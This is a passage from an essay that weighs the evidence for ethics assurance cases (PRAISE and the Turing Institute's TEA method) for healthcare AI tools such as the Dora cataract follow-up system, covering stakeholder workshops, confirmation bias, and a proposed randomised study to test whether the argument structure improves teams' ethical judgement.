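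The Dutch paper argues that automated calls free clinicians for other care tasks. That may be true, but the question raised in the workshops was whether clinicians themselves would be better off, and a saving in staff costs doesn't show that they would be.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* considers telephone follow-up the AI tool with the strongest clinical evidence for monitoring patients after cataract surgery, but warns that the figures of 94 and 86 per cent do not show that such calls can replace conventional visits everywhere. Both papers strengthen the safety part of a PRAISE case, which was already the best supported, but do little for the claims that had stalled.

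### The Turing Institute's workshops

The Alan Turing Institute asked people outside its own team to try its method, which gives its evidence a strength that the Dora study lacks. Its *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* describes workshops on digital mental health technologies with regulators, policy-makers, developers and researchers. Participants first discussed which values mattered to them, and the organisers did not mention SAFE-D so as not to influence the answers. In a second session, two groups used a prototype of the platform to build cases for the imaginary psychiatric decision-support tool.

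Neither group finished. Both spent much of their time on discussion, the method was unfamiliar, and people from different professions found it hard to agree on a goal. The Alan Turing Institute thinks more time and practice would largely remove the first two obstacles, but that the difficulty of agreeing on a goal would be harder to overcome.

In one of the unfinished cases, a good question led to weak evidence. The group concerned about psychiatrists' judgement worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when one's own judgement is better. It thought early-career psychiatrists might be especially reluctant to challenge the tool. As evidence that a team had dealt with the problem, the group proposed mentoring by a senior colleague and a positive self-evaluation by the psychiatrist. Mentoring might help, but a psychiatrist who trusts the tool too much would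 struggle to notice it and could still evaluate herself positively. Because the claim is explicit, a reviewer can at least see this weakness.

After the exercise, 15 people answered an anonymous survey.

| Statement about the method | Strongly agree | Agree | Undecided | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would help in identifying potential ethical risks. | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
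| It would help in communicating to others that a technology is trustworthy. | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The participants were predicting that the method would help, after trying it on an invented product for part of one workshop. Their response was favorable, especially after a difficult exercise, but the survey did not measure how many risks they found or whether they would have found fewer by just talking. The second statement is also a doubtful measure of success, since a misleading argument can be very effective at persuading people that a product is trustworthy. The Alan Turing Institute itself cautions that the sample is small. Its breakdown of the answers by profession doesn't match these totals, so it cannot show whether developers liked the method more than regulators did.

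In the written comments, one policy-maker said they had seen many equality impact assessments that were "little more than a tickbox exercise". A developer said that business deadlines made it hard to find time for ethics, and another asked what incentive companies had to use the method. The Turing researchers suggested that public bodies could require an assurance case from companies bidding for contracts. That would give companies a reason to write one, but also to make it look as favourable as possible.

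The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* also acknowledges that a case may need wide involvement and expertise from across a project, which is particularly difficult for large or scattered teams. It lists benefits including better communication and ethical reflection, but gives no measurements of them.

### What users noticed

The McPin Foundation, a mental health charity, helped run separate workshops for people who had used digital mental health technologies. Participants discussed good and bad uses of the technology, then looked at a fictional development team's claims and said whether each one reassured them and what evidence they would want. They did not have to build a case themselves.

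Several of the participants' points would be hard to get from a technical review. One asked how a language-processing tool would cope with regional words, slang and different languages. Another said that accepting a long privacy policy is not consent if the user is not informed. They also pointed out that someone who stops using an app may be deeply depressed, or may be busy with good things in her life. A company that cited frequent use as evidence of benefit would therefore be relying on an ambiguous measure.

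The point about people who stop using an app came from the first activity, the open discussion of good and bad uses, even though it looks like the sort of criticism that explicit claims should produce. The Alan Turing Institute mostly analysed the two activities together, so it is hard to tell which one many of the other points came from. If most of the good objections came up before anyone had seen a claim, they would be the result of inviting users and giving them time to talk.

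### Digital health and digital twins

Between April and December 2023, Burr and colleagues ran three more workshops, this time on digital health. One was for regulators and policy-makers, including people from the Care Quality Commission and NHS England, one for developers and managers, and one for researchers. Three members of the project team looked for themes separately and then agreed on a final list. Burr and colleagues do not say how many people attended.

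The developers and managers said companies usually think about ethics only after identifying a specific risk, or when harm has occurred and people worry about the company's reputation. They said strong legal requirements, as in data privacy, had brought more resources. A company that writes an ethics case voluntarily would have to overcome this habit, while a case required by a regulator might receive more attention, as happened with safety cases in the North Sea.

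The researchers looked for claims and evidence that would support the fairness of the diabetes software. Several had trouble finding claims about fairness and tended to produce claims about good project management instead, such as having accountable project leads. Such claims are useful, but a well-managed project can still treat a group of patients unfairly. If experienced researchers struggle with this, a busy software team will probably need worked examples, which some participants in the earlier workshops had also asked for.

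TEA has since spread to other subjects. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes a project to show how developers could put a set of principles for digital twins into practice. The project included a community survey and case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a research network on digital twins of the heart. *Fair by design* (2024) uses TEA to argue for the fairness of AI software that supports clinical decisions. Work like this can show that the method suits different kinds of technology, which matters for adoption, but showing that it improves decisions would require evidence of what the teams would have done without it.

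### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. Assurance cases seem prone to it, because the author writes down the conclusion first and then looks for support. Haddon-Cave thought something like this had gone wrong with the Nimrod safety case. In guidance that Burr and colleagues quote, SCSC says that complaints of bias "may very well be justified", since a case typically presents only one side's arguments.

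Moral claims may make it easier for a team to believe what it wants to believe. Testing a triage tool can produce an error rate the team didn't want, but a team that hopes a constraint is not "undue" can choose a comparison that makes the constraint look normal. Each additional explicit claim gives the team another chance to do this.

A sceptic might question two claims in the Dora study. After discussing it among themselves, the participants concluded that Dora does not deceive or misinform people, but they cite no evidence from patients, such as how many realise they are talking to software. They also suggest that patients who cannot use Dora may still benefit because it frees clinicians' time. As support, they say that the average follow-up time on one cataract pathway fell from six weeks to "a target of 3-4 weeks". A target is weaker evidence than a measured wait, and an average for all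 patients would not show whether those who cannot use Dora were seen any sooner.

Three of the team's six members worked for the company that sells Dora, yet the team published doubts about its effect on clinicians and said that some patients might get worse care. A pure marketing exercise would probably not have included these admissions, but they don't show how many other problems the team missed.

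SCSC recommends that teams look for hazards, seek disagreement and discuss evidence against their claims. Recording counter-arguments in the diagram should help if they come from people who believe them. A team that writes its own objections may unintentionally choose ones it can easily answer.

Independent review is a more promising remedy. The researchers in the digital health workshops wanted review boards at set points in a project and bias audits that outsiders could examine. A reviewer who starts with the finished case will assess the claims in it but may not notice a missing one. It would be better to give her a description of the system first, ask her to list her own moral concerns, and only then show her the argument. The number of serious concerns on her list that the team had missed would also roughly measure the team's bias.

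### How much is known about assurance cases in general

Evidence from safety engineering is of limited help here because it does not clearly show that writing an assurance case improves people's judgement. The regulator's survey of North Sea companies could not isolate the effect of writing one.

Burr and colleagues cite research by Liberati and others, who found few empirical studies or case studies on the successful use of safety cases in healthcare. Burr and colleagues say the shortage is worse for TEA because ethics cases are so new.

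Even strong results for safety cases would apply only partly to ethics cases. Moral mistakes are less likely than factual ones to show up in a team's records, so a team that writes ethics cases would get less practice at noticing them.

### PRAISE's own tests

PRAISE's designers said in advance what would count as evidence that it works. A team should be able to apply it in practice. It should cover the concerns that existing tools cover and help people identify issues that other methods would not make clear. Working through it should also lead to concrete changes that make a system's effects more equitable.

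Dora passes the first test reasonably well. Six people worked through the whole argument in four workshops and produced results that an outsider can follow. They did so partly by leaving out environmental damage and provisionally assuming that the constraints on autonomy were acceptable. A full case involving patients, clinicians and regulators would be harder, and the Turing workshops suggest that agreement between professions can take longer than planned.

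The result on the second test is unclear. The team found issues beyond accuracy and cost, but nobody compared the method with another to see whether it would also have found them. Even a modest comparison would have helped. Before the first workshop, each participant could have written down every ethical concern they had about Dora, and afterwards the team could have counted how many of its findings were new.

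The workshops partly pass the third test because they produced concrete proposals, which is progress compared with a general commitment to fairness. To pass fully, the proposals would have to be adopted and then checked to see whether clinicians and disadvantaged patients were better off.

PRAISE's designers also hope that, in the longer run, people will welcome and adopt systems with such cases more readily than systems without them. Even then, this would be weak evidence that the cases had improved the systems, because careful companies are probably more likely both to write an ethics case and to make a good product. People may also welcome a bad product because its ethics case reassures them.

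### A study that could separate the argument from the workshop

The Dora and TEA projects combined time set aside for ethics, people from different backgrounds, a skilled facilitator and an argument structure, any of which could improve a team's thinking. To isolate the effect of the argument structure, researchers would have to keep the other three the same.

Researchers could randomly assign teams of four to three groups. The first group would have an open discussion about the ethics of a system, the second would get a one-page list of the four principles with questions under each, and the third would build a PRAISE argument. All the teams would have the same amount of time and equally experienced facilitators. If the teams with the list did as well as those with PRAISE, the reminder to consider certain topics would be the useful part, and the structure of goals and evidence would have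 added little.

Each team would study the same file on an invented triage tool, in which the researchers had hidden 12 ethical problems. One might be a test report that omits patients with unusual symptoms, and another a rota that gives nurses no time to check the rankings. Some of the problems should fall outside PRAISE's headings, such as the existence of a cheaper alternative or the lack of anyone liable for an error. Otherwise the study would mostly test whether people can find problems that the headings point them to.

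Before and after the exercise, each team would say whether the hospital should use the tool, use it with changes or reject it. Assessors would receive a list of the team's concerns and recommendations, without the diagrams, so that they could not tell which method the team had used. They would count the hidden problems the team had found, its false alarms, and the recommendations that would fix something. A panel including patients and nurses could judge how serious any unplanned findings were.

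A convincing answer would need a lot of people. Suppose the number of problems found varies between teams with a standard deviation of 2, and the researchers want to detect an average difference of 1.5 problems between two groups. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1.5² ≈ 28 teams.

Three groups would therefore need about 84 teams, or 336 people, which is a large undertaking for a small research field.

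A cheaper version could use real projects. Every team would hold an open discussion and record its concerns. Half the teams would then build an ethics argument, while the other half continued the discussion for the same length of time. The second group is needed for comparison because most people think of something new when they return to a problem. The study would probably be too small to give a precise answer, but the teams would have real deadlines and a product to sell. The researchers could also return six months later to see which recommendations the companies had carried out.
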